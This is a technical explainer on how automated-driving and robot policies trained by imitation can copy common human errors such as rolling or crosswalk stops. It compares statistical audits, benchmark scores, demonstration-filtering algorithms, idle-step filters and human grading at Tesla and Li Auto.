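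| 10 | 4 | 3 | 35% | 99% |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 76% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 7 | 6 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With five passes, the audit still finds most of the 70% errors but misses most of the 30% ones.

Grouping places by type can reveal errors that are hard to detect at any single place. Suppose the fleet has recorded two passes at each of 1,000 hidden stop signs. At the background rate, the 2,000 passes would contain about 40 violations, give or take six. If drivers err 30% of the time at all of the signs, there will be about 600. Even if only one sign in twenty has the problem, the expected total is 68, well above chance. In that case, though, the count doesn't show which signs are responsible, and two passes per sign are too few to identify them.

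### Choosing the contexts

An audit can only find an error if the operator groups the data in a way that separates the error from ordinary driving. Suppose low evening sun makes drivers miss a sign on 30% of passes, they break the rule on 2% of other passes, and 4 of the 20 passes at each place happen in low sun. Such a place would reach the threshold of five violations less than 1% of the time. Grouping evening passes from all west-facing approaches would make the error obvious.

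It is better to test place, sign type, weather and time of day separately, then try the combinations that have a plausible cause, such as sun and direction. Dividing the data by everything at once leaves too few passes in each context. Four kinds of weather and five times of day, for example, would split each place into 20 contexts with an average of one pass in each. Every additional division also adds tests, which produce more false alarms.

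*SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings from signalized intersections in several Chinese cities, combines maps, signal states and vehicle paths to detect violations automatically. The rates also varied strongly by city, with potential wrong-way driving by motor vehicles highest in Xi'an, at 4.28%. A single national background rate would therefore produce false alarms in some cities and hide local errors in others.

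The map may also lack the relevant feature. If it doesn't record hedges, a query can't find the stop signs hidden behind them. Grouping scenes by how similarly the network represents them could help, because a policy can copy a local habit only if it can distinguish the context where the habit occurs from others.

### How often recorded drivers break the rules

Public datasets give some idea of how often drivers break traffic rules. In the highD dataset, filmed by drone over German motorways, about 63% of vehicles kept a safe distance from the vehicles ahead, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule tested.

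The closest comparison for the stop sign behind the hedge is inD, another German drone dataset. At two of its intersections, about 90% of vehicles complied with a stop-sign rule that required a three-second standstill in front of the line. Some of the others rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it. The 90% figure overstates compliance, because most of the vehicles never came to a stop sign but still counted as compliant. If only a fifth of the vehicles came to one, about half of those broke the rule.

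*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured how far US drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset departed from two rules. Slightly more than half always kept a three-second gap to the vehicle ahead. More than 60% kept to the speed limit, and almost none exceeded it by more than a third. The speed figures exclude vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit, which were mostly parked or stuck in traffic, so they describe drivers who were free to speed.

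Kurenkov and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, applied the same thresholds to four datasets. These are the shares of road users in the training data, or in all the data for DeepUrban:

| Dataset | Recorded from | Faster than 14 m/s | Acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² | Crossed a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Car | 4.48% | 9.57% | 0.16% |
| nuPlan | Car | 1.32% | 1.32% | 0.88% |
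| Argoverse 2 | Car | 6.32% | 11.66% | 0.78% |
| DeepUrban | Drone | 3.01% | 0.00% | 0.04% |

The speed column isn't a rate of speeding, because 14 metres per second (50 km/h) is a typical urban limit and may be legal on a faster road. In the acceleration column, most of the difference between Argoverse 2 and DeepUrban probably comes from the sensors. Braking at 6 m/s² is an emergency stop, and it is hard to believe that one road user in nine did something similar in Argoverse 2 while almost nobody did in DeepUrban.

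### Bad driving or bad labels

Kurenkov and colleagues found speeds of almost 100 metres per second (360 km/h) in the Lyft data. They also found vehicles more than 3 metres over a solid line, probably because the software had misjudged their size or the direction they were facing. In the Waymo data, Bogdoll and colleagues traced some apparent tailgating to overlapping vehicle detections.

Errors like these are more likely when the sensors are on a moving car. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) points out that Waymo's vehicle paths come from software that detects and tracks other road users from Waymo's own cars, whereas the comparison recordings came from an overhead camera. Kurenkov and colleagues generally found less noise in drone data.

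An operator can remove impossible speeds automatically. A map error is harder to filter out because it can look like a systematic local error. If the map puts a stop line a metre too far back, careful drivers who stop at the real line will appear to cross the mapped one on every pass. The location will fail the statistical test, and more data will only make the result look more certain. Someone has to compare the car's position with the painted line in the video to tell which kind of error it is.

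A violation rate close to 100% can come from a mistake in the formal rule or from a widespread habit. Esterle and colleagues suggest that it probably indicates a mistake in the rule. That is sensible to suspect first, but an operator who discarded all such results would miss the most widespread habits. If Tesla's figure of 0.5% for full stops is right, drivers violate the rule to stop fully at stop signs 99.5% of the time.

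Reviewers who know that every clip comes from a suspicious place may see violations that aren't there. Mixing in clips from similar places that passed the test would show how often this happens, and might also reveal errors that the automatic count missed.

### When the recorded driver loses points

Benchmarks for driving software offer a ready-made outside standard, and some of them have scored the human drivers too. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark that takes a planned path, simulates it for four seconds against the recorded traffic and calculates

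score = N · D · (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, or to 0.5 if it hits a static object. D falls to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. P is the car's progress along the route relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. T is 1 if the car keeps a safe time margin to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

On the unfiltered data, the human drivers scored 91%, while a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79%. The benchmark then removes easy scenes and every scene where the human scored below 80%, after which the humans score 95%. The 80% cutoff is meant to remove faulty annotations and ensure that each scene has an acceptable solution. But it would also remove scenes where the human drove badly, so an auditor should start with the scenes this cutoff discards.

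In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) bent and stretched each recorded path into thousands of alternatives and scored them in simulation. In 55% of 95,998 scenes, at least one of the alternatives they kept scored higher than the human's path. The best alternative scored 4.65 points higher on average.

For almost all human paths that scored below 95, the lost points came from progress alone, so this result doesn't mean that people drove badly in half of the scenes. A perfectly safe and comfortable driver who covers 88% of the possible distance scores 95, and may just have been in no hurry. With thousands of attempts per scene, a search will often find a slightly faster path. The other cars also follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does, so the simulation can't show how they would have reacted.

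For rolling stops, the NAVSIM score points the wrong way. It has no term for stop signs, but it rewards progress.

The second version of the benchmark, by Cao and colleagues, adds checks for obeying traffic lights, keeping to the lane and driving in the right direction. It also filters out a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation in that scene. The filter is meant to avoid penalising software for faulty labels or for sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly using the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. But it also means that a policy isn't penalised for running a red light if the recorded driver ran it too, so anyone using this score to look for copied errors should switch the filter off.

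Waymo's benchmark relies on human judgement instead. For one critical moment in each scene, trained raters choose three possible paths and score them. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one path has to score 6 or more. A model's path gets the same score as a rated path if the two are close enough. Beyond that distance, the score falls progressively to a minimum of 4.

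*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by this measure, the paths Waymo's cars actually took scored 8.13 on the validation set. The paper's model, trained to predict recorded driving, scored 8.12. The best rated path doesn't always get 10 points, and a recorded path can lose points just because it is far from all three rated ones, so the missing 1.87 points don't necessarily mean nearly one serious mistake per scene. The recordings also mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's software, so 8.13 isn't purely a human score.

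The benchmark is too coarse to detect the error at the hedge. For a car initially travelling at 11 metres per second or more, Xu and colleagues accept a difference of up to 7.2 metres along the road after five seconds. A stop in the crosswalk could therefore receive the same full score as a legal stop a few metres further back. To learn whether raters prefer another path to the driver's, an operator would have to ask them to rate the driver's path alongside the alternatives.

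### What a rule leaves out

Some traffic laws are too vague for an operator to count violations without first choosing a threshold. German law says that a driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. Esterle and colleagues found a court ruling that set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and they used it for cars too because they had no better figure. The law also lets drivers pass on the right in dense traffic but doesn't define "dense", so the researchers chose eight vehicles within 20 metres. An operator can repeat the count with several plausible values and give priority to places that stand out under all of them.

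Laws can also conflict. Where a lane ends, German law requires drivers to merge alternately, but another rule gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way. Esterle and colleagues note that the law doesn't make the merging rule an exception to the right-of-way rule. A driver may therefore break one rule by following the other.

Breaking a rule can be the right decision. A delivery van that parks in the same place every morning will produce a cluster of line crossings by drivers sensibly going around it. Xu and colleagues give the example of partly leaving the road to avoid an emergency. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that slightly bending the rules keeps traffic flowing, and that automated cars need to know how people do it. The reviewers therefore have to record both whether the driver broke a rule and why.

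Where no rule applies, the operator can count outcomes such as near misses, but these are rare. Kurenkov and colleagues estimate that 0.42% of road users in the Argoverse 2 training data came within two seconds of a collision. At a place with ten times that risk, 20 passes would produce an average of 0.84 such events, with about an 80% chance of one or none.

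## Filtering and weighting demonstrations by computed scores

An audit finds only violations of rules that someone has written down, and people then have to watch the clips it flags. With millions of clips, an operator may prefer a program that scores every clip and removes the worst, or makes them count for less. The loss for behavioral cloning then becomes

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A weight wᵢ of 0 removes a recorded pair, and a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Some methods give high weights to demonstrations that agree with the rest of the data. Others run the trained policy and trace its successes and failures back to the demonstrations. A more recent approach keeps every demonstration but assumes that the demonstrator may have intended a slightly different action from the one recorded. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on robot arms and simple simulations, so their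 value for a fleet of cars has to be inferred from how they work.

### Scores that reward agreement

If the operator knows who recorded each demonstration, a program can rate people by comparing them with one another. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, an early method of this kind. When there are K possible actions, it assumes that demonstrator i chooses action a in situation s with probability

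P(a | s, i) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / K

Here π* is the ideal policy and ρᵢ(s) is demonstrator i's expertise in state s, which ranges from 0 for choosing actions at random to 1 for following the ideal policy. Training needs no expertise labels. It adjusts the policy and the expertise values together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, so demonstrators whose actions look random have less influence on the policy.

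This works well when bad demonstrators act at random. In a simulated grid with moving obstacles, nine of ten demonstrators chose almost all their actions randomly. Behavioral cloning earned an average reward of 0.18 and ILEED earned 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. The gains were smaller with human demonstrators. On a task where a robot arm puts a square nut on a rod, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time across seven mixtures of human demonstrations, compared with 61.6% for a version of behavioral cloning with memory. When trained on all the demonstrations, both methods succeeded 78% of the time. ILEED also ranked five groups of chess players in the order of their ratings, although its estimates of their expertise ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

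The formula can't represent an error that most people share, because a random choice between two actions is wrong half of the time, and the model can't treat anything more common than that as a mistake. Suppose 70% of drivers always stop in the crosswalk at the stop sign behind the hedge, and the other 30% always stop behind the line. If expertise can vary from place to place, the best fit treats the crosswalk as the ideal choice and gives the careful drivers an expertise of 0 there. The average loss is then 0.21, compared with 0.49 if the model treated the legal stop as ideal and the majority as incompetent.

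A driver's record elsewhere could help, because ILEED can also give each person a single expertise value for all situations, as it did in most of the experiments. If the careful drivers never make a mistake and every choice has two options, the model favours the legal stop at the hedge only when the other drivers choose wrongly more than about 29% of the time everywhere else. That is unlikely if their error is local. This version of ILEED also couldn't be used on Tesla's clips, because they are anonymous. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of bad demonstrations is simple and leave other kinds of error to future work.

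DemInf needs no identities. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score each demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The score is high when people's actions vary widely overall but are easy to predict from the situation. DemInf compresses the images and actions into short lists of numbers, estimates each pair's contribution to the score from how many other recorded pairs lie close to it, and averages these contributions over each demonstration. It then discards the demonstrations with the lowest averages. Hejna and colleagues advise against discarding single moments, because the instant a gripper closes is hard to predict but essential to the task.

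On RoboMimic, a benchmark of demonstrations by people with different levels of skill, filtering with DemInf raised the success rate by over 10% on the can task. On the square-nut task, it was the only tested method that beat training on all the demonstrations. But when a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better than training on the half with the highest DemInf scores, even though the operators had deliberately made mistakes in 30 of the 60.

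At the hedge, the score ranks illegal crosswalk stops above legal ones. For distinct actions, one pair contributes log[p(a | s) / p(a)], where p(a | s) is the action's share in that situation and p(a) is its share in the whole pool. Suppose that 2% of all stops in the pool are in a crosswalk, compared with 70% of stops at the hedge. A crosswalk stop at the hedge then contributes 3.6, and a legal stop contributes −1.2. Even if only 30% of drivers erred there, the crosswalk stop would get 2.7 and the legal one −0.3. The formula favors local habits because it gives higher scores to actions that are common in one situation but rare elsewhere.

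The loss can also serve as an agreement score. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) trains robots on software-generated demonstrations and drops those with a high loss under the policy they are meant to improve. The paper applies this filter only to runs that completed the task, which limits the harm. In a fleet, however, a policy that has learned to stop in the crosswalk has a much higher loss on a legal stop than on another crosswalk stop, so such a filter would discard the clips most able to correct the policy.

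### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Instead of comparing people with one another, an operator can ask how each demonstration affects what the policy achieves. Removing each one in turn and retraining would take as many training runs as there are demonstrations. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the answer from a single trained policy:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
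2. Run it a number of times and record R = 1 for each success and R = −1 for each failure.
3. For each action the policy took in those runs, estimate how much a little more weight on each demonstration would have raised that action's probability.
4. Multiply these estimates by R and average them over the runs.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

The third step uses an influence function. For an action a′ that the policy took in situation s′, and a recorded pair (s, a), the influence is

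−∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and ℓ is the loss on the recorded pair. H is the matrix that describes how the training loss curves, and it is used to convert a small change in a pair's weight into a change in the network's parameters. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed runs more likely or the actions in successful runs less likely.

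One experiment comes close to a case where most demonstrators make the same error. A robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin into place in two-thirds of the demonstrations, and picked it up and repositioned it first in the rest. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot could not see, so that sliding became unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. When trained on demonstrations selected by CUPID, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials, about as often as when the researchers selected them knowing which strategy would work. DemInf rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations lower in quality, and the policy trained on its selection still slid the bin.

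The people who slid the bin made no mistake, since sliding worked for the bin they had. But the experiment shows that an outcome score can overturn a two-to-one majority, even without any examples of success. Failure was easy to detect here because a bin that isn't tucked away counts as a failure in every run. With only 25 trials per policy, small differences don't mean much, but chance is unlikely to explain a jump from none to 21 or 22 successes.

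CUPID also tested a task with books, in which demonstrators pulled the target book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Most of the horizontal pulls happened to be in front of a white background, so the policy learned to respond to the background and succeeded only 44% of the time. CUPID removed many of the demonstrations responsible, which raised the success rate to 84%.

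*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes more simply. Its method, Demo-SCORE, runs several versions of the policy saved during training and trains a small classifier to predict, from the robot's state at one moment, whether that run will succeed. The classifier rates every moment of each human demonstration, and Demo-SCORE discards demonstrations whose average predicted chance of success is below the average for the runs. To avoid learning the quirks of one version of the policy, Demo-SCORE chooses among classifiers by testing them on runs of another version. Without that test, the average success rate on a simulated square-nut task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

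Training on all the demonstrations gave a 79.9% success rate on the same task, and weighting them by how well the policy already predicted them gave 79.2%. Demo-SCORE still reached 92% with only ten runs per saved version of the policy. One mixture contained 200 human demonstrations and 400 from a script that grasped the nut by its side. The policy trained on the filtered data succeeded 96.5% of the time. The filter removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture, so it seems able to reject even a majority.

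Demo-SCORE rejects strategies that the policy can't reproduce reliably, even if they work for people. All the demonstrations in these experiments had completed the task. On a real robot, it mostly removed demonstrations of picking up a strawberry from above. The average gain over four real tasks was almost 30 percentage points.

Demo-SCORE needs both successes and failures to train its classifier, so it could not work on the recycling bin task, where every run failed. In the book task, Agia and colleagues report that it appeared to associate failure with the stacked book, which was present when runs failed, rather than with the white background that caused the wrong pull.

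### Guessing what the person meant

A recorded action can also be a clumsy version of the right one. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, let the policy choose any action within a distance Δ of the recorded one. Their method, Counter-BC, minimizes

L(π) = −Σᵢ Σₐ′ π̂(a′ | sᵢ) log π(a′ | sᵢ)

where a′ runs over a sample of actions within Δ of aᵢ, and π̂ is the policy's own distribution, rescaled so that the probabilities of those actions add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a single nearby action, wherever in the circle that action lies. A network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations, so this freedom leads it to a smoother rule than the jittery one in the recordings. When Δ is zero, the method is ordinary behavioral cloning. When Δ is very large, any consistent policy will do, however little it resembles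 the demonstrations.

Sagheb and Losey asked 20 people to steer a robot arm with a joystick and hit an air hockey puck. Each person played for two recorded minutes and sometimes missed. Policies trained with Counter-BC on 10 to 160 seconds of this data hit the puck more often than those trained with behavioral cloning or two other methods. One of those two was a simplified version of ILEED without the demonstrators' identities, so this was not a fair test of ILEED. Counter-BC also usually did best in simulations with artificial noise, but the noise was centred on the right action. It could do worse than behavioral cloning when Δ was set too high.

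Sagheb and Losey recommend the method for people who share an intention but differ in skill. The drivers at the hedge share an intention, but it is to stop in the crosswalk. Suppose 70% of them stop 2 metres past the line and 30% stop at the line. With Δ at 1 metre, the only position close enough to both groups is 1 metre past the line, so the policy stops there, which matches neither group and is still illegal. With Δ at 2 metres, the policy may stop anywhere between the two groups, and nothing in the loss favours the legal end. With Δ below 1 metre, no position is close enough to both groups, and the method favours the minority no more than ordinary cloning does.

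### When an outcome score can save the careful 30%

CUPID's formula shows how an outcome score would rate clips from the hedge. Suppose N clips come from hidden stop signs, 70% of them show a stop in the crosswalk, and the policy can set the probability of a crosswalk stop there without affecting anything else. Slightly increasing the weight of one crosswalk clip raises that probability in proportion to 0.3/N, while the same increase for a legal clip lowers it in proportion to 0.7/N. The table gives the resulting scores, multiplied by N.

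| How the policy acts in the test runs | How the test counts a crosswalk stop | Score of a crosswalk clip | Score of a legal clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, so 70% crosswalk | Failure | −0.60 | +1.40 |
| Samples, so 70% crosswalk | Success | 0 | 0 |
| Sharpens, so always crosswalk | Failure | −0.43 | +1.00 |
| Sharpens, so always crosswalk | Success | +0.43 | −1.00 |

If the test counts a stop in the crosswalk as a failure, the legal clips always score higher. If it counts both kinds of stop as successes and the policy samples its actions, the scores average zero and the ranking depends on chance. The last row is worse than a chance ranking, because the sharpened policy always stops in the crosswalk, the test always counts this as a success, and the clips that trained the policy to stop there get the credit. The outcome score then becomes an agreement score, and filtering by it discards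 the careful drivers' clips.

Whether the test detects the error therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm. Checking that the vehicle reached its destination doesn't detect stops in the crosswalk, and counting collisions and near misses rarely does. If 1% of these stops lead to a near miss, 25 test runs, the number Agia and colleagues used for each real robot task, have a 78% chance of recording none. A score that rewards progress, such as NAVSIM's, may even favour the error.

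An operator could have the test check the position of the stop line, but applying the same check directly to the clips, as in the audit, would find the bad ones without influence functions or test runs. Outcome scores are more useful when the result is easy to see and the cause is hard to find, as with the recycling bin and the white background. For example, an operator could use them to find which clips taught a car to brake too late for a particular bend, if the simulator or test track reproduces the bend well enough.

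### Robots that learned to freeze

Faults that recur across pooled robot data often have little to do with the demonstrators' skill. In BridgeData V2, a collection of robot-arm demonstrations that many laboratories use, the first recorded action of every demonstration was all zeros, meaning no movement. The training data for OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, included this collection. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that early versions of the model frequently predicted all zeros and froze. Removing the first step of each demonstration cured most of the freezing.

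RT-2-X, trained without that correction, often froze too. The model is proprietary and couldn't be retrained, so OpenVLA tested it using its second most probable action at every step, as RT-2-X's developers had done. The robot then performed much better. Sharpening had failed because the most common recorded action was wrong.

None of the scores above would have dealt with this fault well. An action that appears at the start of every demonstration is perfectly predictable, so scores based on agreement would rate it highly. Hejna and colleagues warn that DemInf can favour demonstrations with long pauses for this reason, and recommend filtering the pauses out beforehand. Outcome scores would detect that the robot wasn't moving, but removing whole demonstrations can't help when all of them contain the fault, so the repair had to remove only the faulty step from each one.

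People also pause of their own accord. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) found that demonstrators often hesitate before a difficult movement, such as a precise grasp, and that policies trained on their data stop at the same point and may never continue. Unlike a person, a policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long it has paused, and if it doesn't move, the next observation looks the same.

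DROID, a pooled dataset of about 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions, has a similar problem. *Training on DROID*, a guide for the open-source robot-training program openpi, reports that the robot doesn't move in many of the steps, partly because of the virtual-reality controls used to steer it. openpi skips any step whose next stretch of actions is largely idle, and the guide reports that filtering significantly improved the policies. openpi added an improved version of this filter in September 2025.

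Such a filter needs a definition of "idle". *SCAP* (2026) counts a step as idle if every arm joint turns by less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's width changes by less than 0.0001 metres. It removes these steps however short the pause, then checks that joining the remaining steps doesn't create sudden jumps. The paper cautions that these checks don't justify removing waits for contact when the robot is deployed. In *CrafterDojo* (2025), which trains agents for a survival game, half of the recorded actions did nothing. The researchers removed actions issued while the agent slept and idle stretches shorter than 20 steps. They kept longer stretches, in which the agent might, for example, be waiting behind a stone for a skeleton to stop shooting. The agent's score rose from 95.48 to 97.68. The researchers didn't test a filter that removes every wait, so the experiment doesn't show how much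 keeping the long ones helped.

For cars, waiting is often the correct action. If a driver waits at a stop sign for three seconds and the recording is sampled five times a second, it contains about 15 pairs with no movement. An idle filter like those used on robot data would delete most of these pairs but keep the braking before them and the acceleration after. The remaining examples at very low speed would mostly show the car pulling away, so a careful driver's full stop would look close to a rolling stop in the filtered data.

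Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead left the pauses in the data. When their robot got stuck, they nudged its arm back towards its starting position, which raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points in simulation and by 15 to 35 on a real plug-and-socket task. Nudging is reasonable for an arm over a table, but not for a car stopped at a red light.

### Filters on the largest datasets

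Engineers who assemble thousands of hours of robot data mostly rely on simpler checks. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes automated tests on roughly 10,200 hours of recordings, including tests for extreme values, sudden changes in speed, and movements that don't match the recorded commands. The tests marked 135 hours, or 1.3%, as invalid. *PrimeSim* (2026) draws on 30,110 hours from 22 kinds of robot and discards sequences with jumps in the actions that suggest a sensor or logging fault. None of these tests would catch a demonstrator's mistake that is smooth and correctly recorded, such as a smooth stop in the crosswalk.

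Some projects also use a basic outcome filter. *Cloak* (2026) follows openpi in dropping every DROID episode labeled "failure", about 22% of roughly 95,000. The label records whether the robot completed the task, so this filter removes failed attempts but keeps bad habits in successful ones. OpenVLA's developers removed DROID entirely for the last third of training because the model was learning it slowly. They treated slow learning as a sign of low value, but models can also be slow to learn unfamiliar and varied data.

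The more elaborate scores have been tested on much smaller datasets. CUPID's simulated tasks had 300 demonstrations each, and DemInf's largest dataset had 1,000. Hejna and colleagues name DROID as a goal for future work. Agia and colleagues say that scoring a full dataset with CUPID takes about as much compute as training the policy, and suggest scoring only a subset selected by a method that needs less compute. For a fleet, the audit by context could select that subset. Agia and colleagues also found that demonstrations chosen with a small policy improved a much larger one, so scoring with a small policy could reduce the compute further.

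### What else the filter removes

A bad demonstration can still contain useful driving. The clip that ends in the crosswalk also shows how to follow the road, brake smoothly and notice a cyclist. If an operator has 20 passes at one address and removes the 14 with a crosswalk stop, the policy has only six from which to learn everything else about that approach. Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE can leave a policy with examples of fewer situations. They recommend using it in the final stage of training rather than the first, where broad data may help.

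Removing fewer clips may be enough, since discarding just over 57% of the crosswalk clips would put the legal stop in the majority, and a sharpened policy would then choose it. Giving each legal clip 2.4 times the weight of a crosswalk clip would have the same effect without removing anything. The operator can also remove only the faulty part of a clip. In the simulated nut task, Demo-SCORE reached 93.4% when it filtered short stretches, slightly below the 94.4% it reached when it filtered whole demonstrations.

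The share of demonstrations that can be removed without hurting the policy varies widely by task. Agia and colleagues found that a policy could learn to lift a cube from about 15% of the demonstrations. On a harder task with two arms, a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations did better than one trained on all of them. But on the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, even though some came from operators the benchmark rates as poor. CUPID ranks the demonstrations but doesn't determine how many to keep.

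Filters can also flag a legitimate alternative as a fault. If 80% of drivers pass a stalled car on the left and 20% on the right, filtering by agreement score may remove the second group, leaving the policy with no example to follow when the left side is blocked. Outcome scores avoid this only if the tests include a case where the less common method is needed. Tests with the original recycling bin, for example, would not have shown why the pick-and-place demonstrations were worth keeping.

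Some pipelines protect variety by limiting how many similar demonstrations they keep. *Physical Words* (2026) compares demonstrations of the same task in the same scene, treats them as near-duplicates if the robot's wrist positions at key moments differ by less than 2 centimetres, and keeps at most two from each group. If an operator applied the same idea at the hedge, and all the crosswalk stops formed one group and all the legal stops another, two clips of each would remain and the majority would lose its advantage. But at an ordinary stop sign where 98 out of 100 drivers stop legally, the rule would also leave two clips of each, so a rare slip would count as much as the correct stop.

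## Filtering by human graders

Computed scores tend to favour whatever most drivers do, unless the operator supplies a test that counts the common action as a failure. A person watching the clip could provide that test. She can see, without a formula, that a car crossed a solid line to avoid a fallen branch, or that a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb. But she may well make the same error when she drives, and she can only filter it out if she notices it and regards it as an error.

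### Tesla's five-star drivers

The best-known account of such grading is in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, which Greenspun (2023) quotes in a blog post. Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff said Tesla's new driving network would be better than the average driver because it used data from humans only "when they handled a situation well". Labelers, many in Buffalo, New York, watched and graded customers' videos. Musk wanted driving worthy of "a five-star Uber driver", and Tesla trained the network on the videos that met this standard.

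Uber's star ratings come from passengers, who notice hard braking and jerky steering. Few would deduct a star because the car rolled through an empty intersection at walking pace. Requiring a five-star rating therefore excludes reckless drivers, whose uncommon behavior sharpening would suppress anyway, but may let through a habit that most people share.

Tesla was already grading clips this way by early 2023. According to Musk, version 12 still needed special training to obey stop signs, so ordinary grading had apparently not removed the habit of rolling through them. The graders may have considered rolling stops good driving, or they may have rejected nearly all of them and still approved more rolling stops than full ones.

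### One full stop in 200

That can happen even with a very good grader. Suppose Elluswamy's figure of 0.5% is right and the graders review 1,000,000 approaches to stop signs. Drivers stop fully on 5,000 of them and roll through on 995,000. If the graders pass 95% of the full stops and 5% of the rolling ones, they keep

0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750 full stops

0.05 × 995,000 = 49,750 rolling stops

Only 8.7% of the selected clips show a full stop, although the graders judged 95% of all the clips correctly. A policy that samples its actions would stop on 8.7% of its approaches instead of 0.5%, but a sharpened policy would still roll through every time.

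In general, if p is the share of full stops in the raw data, t the share of them that graders pass, and f the share of rolling stops that they pass by mistake, then

full stops kept / rolling stops kept = [p / (1 − p)] · (t / f)

Full stops become the majority when f is below t·p/(1 − p), which is about 0.48% here. Passing every full stop would raise that limit only to 0.50%, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how rarely graders pass rolling stops. In the table, t is fixed at 95% throughout, and f is fixed at 5% in the middle column.

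| Full stops in the raw data | Full stops after grading | False-pass rate at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.7% | 0.48% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 89% | 41% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |

Grading works much better against an error that 70% of drivers make than against one that nearly everybody makes. At the stop sign behind the hedge, where 30% of drivers stop legally, graders could wrongly pass two out of five crosswalk stops and legal stops would still be the majority of those passed. Where only 0.5% of drivers stop legally, graders could wrongly pass only about one rolling stop in 210. To show with 95% confidence that a grader is that accurate, the company would have to test her on about 630 known rolling stops, and she would have to reject them all.

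Watching a million 30-second clips once takes about 8,300 hours. Reuters reported that about 300 people worked in Tesla's Utah labeling office in mid-2025, so each would need to watch about 28 hours of clips. Tesla could afford the labour, but the grades might not be accurate.

### Choosing drivers instead of clips

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, has selected its data by driver. Lang Xianpeng, who led its work on automated driving, described the method in a 2024 interview, translated in KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*. The company's teams based their standard for a high-quality driver on their own subjective evaluations of how cars performed. Drivers fell short if they often accelerated or braked sharply, steered suddenly or triggered automatic emergency braking. Only 3% of Li Auto's 800,000 owners, about 24,000 people, qualified.

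Rating each driver instead of each clip can get around the base-rate problem when a habit is particular to the driver. Suppose one driver always stops fully and another never does, and a check with the error rates above judges 200 approaches by each. It will pass about 190 of the careful driver's approaches and about 10 of the other's, so the company can easily tell them apart. But the company has to know which clips came from the same driver, and Tesla's anonymous clips don't show that.

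The method helps much less with a systematic local error, because the error comes from the place rather than the driver. If smooth drivers stop in the crosswalk at the hedge as often as everyone else, 70% of the selected drivers' clips still show the error. Li Auto's criteria might even make the problem worse, since rolling through a stop sign takes less braking than stopping. Lang mentions no test of whether drivers obeyed the law.

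Keeping 3% of drivers also leaves many places without examples. At an address that 20 different owners have driven through, there is a 54% chance that none of them qualified. The policy then has to drive there as it would in similar places.

*Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) describes how Li Auto built a collection by searching its recordings for difficult scenes and then filtering them by hand. The paper warns that keeping standards consistent across fleets takes a lot of human effort.

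Li Auto later decided that it had chosen the wrong kind of driver to imitate. According to 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* (2025), Li Auto's chief executive, Li Xiang, said that a "veteran driver" may drive in a way that suits the driver but not the passengers. The company's new ideal was a chauffeur who drives state guests and leaves nobody dissatisfied. Passenger comfort is a reasonable goal, but like Uber's star ratings, it doesn't account for pedestrians. By then Li Auto was also moving from imitation towards reinforcement learning.

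### Told to ignore the signs

Graders can also let errors through because their employer told them to. In September 2024 Business Insider published interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers who labeled clips from customers' cars. Seven said Tesla sometimes took a relaxed view of traffic rules, according to a passage that Quartz quotes. Some said they had been told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to obey the signs. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality" and thought the aim was to make the car drive like a human. Neither Quartz nor InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* reports a response from Tesla.

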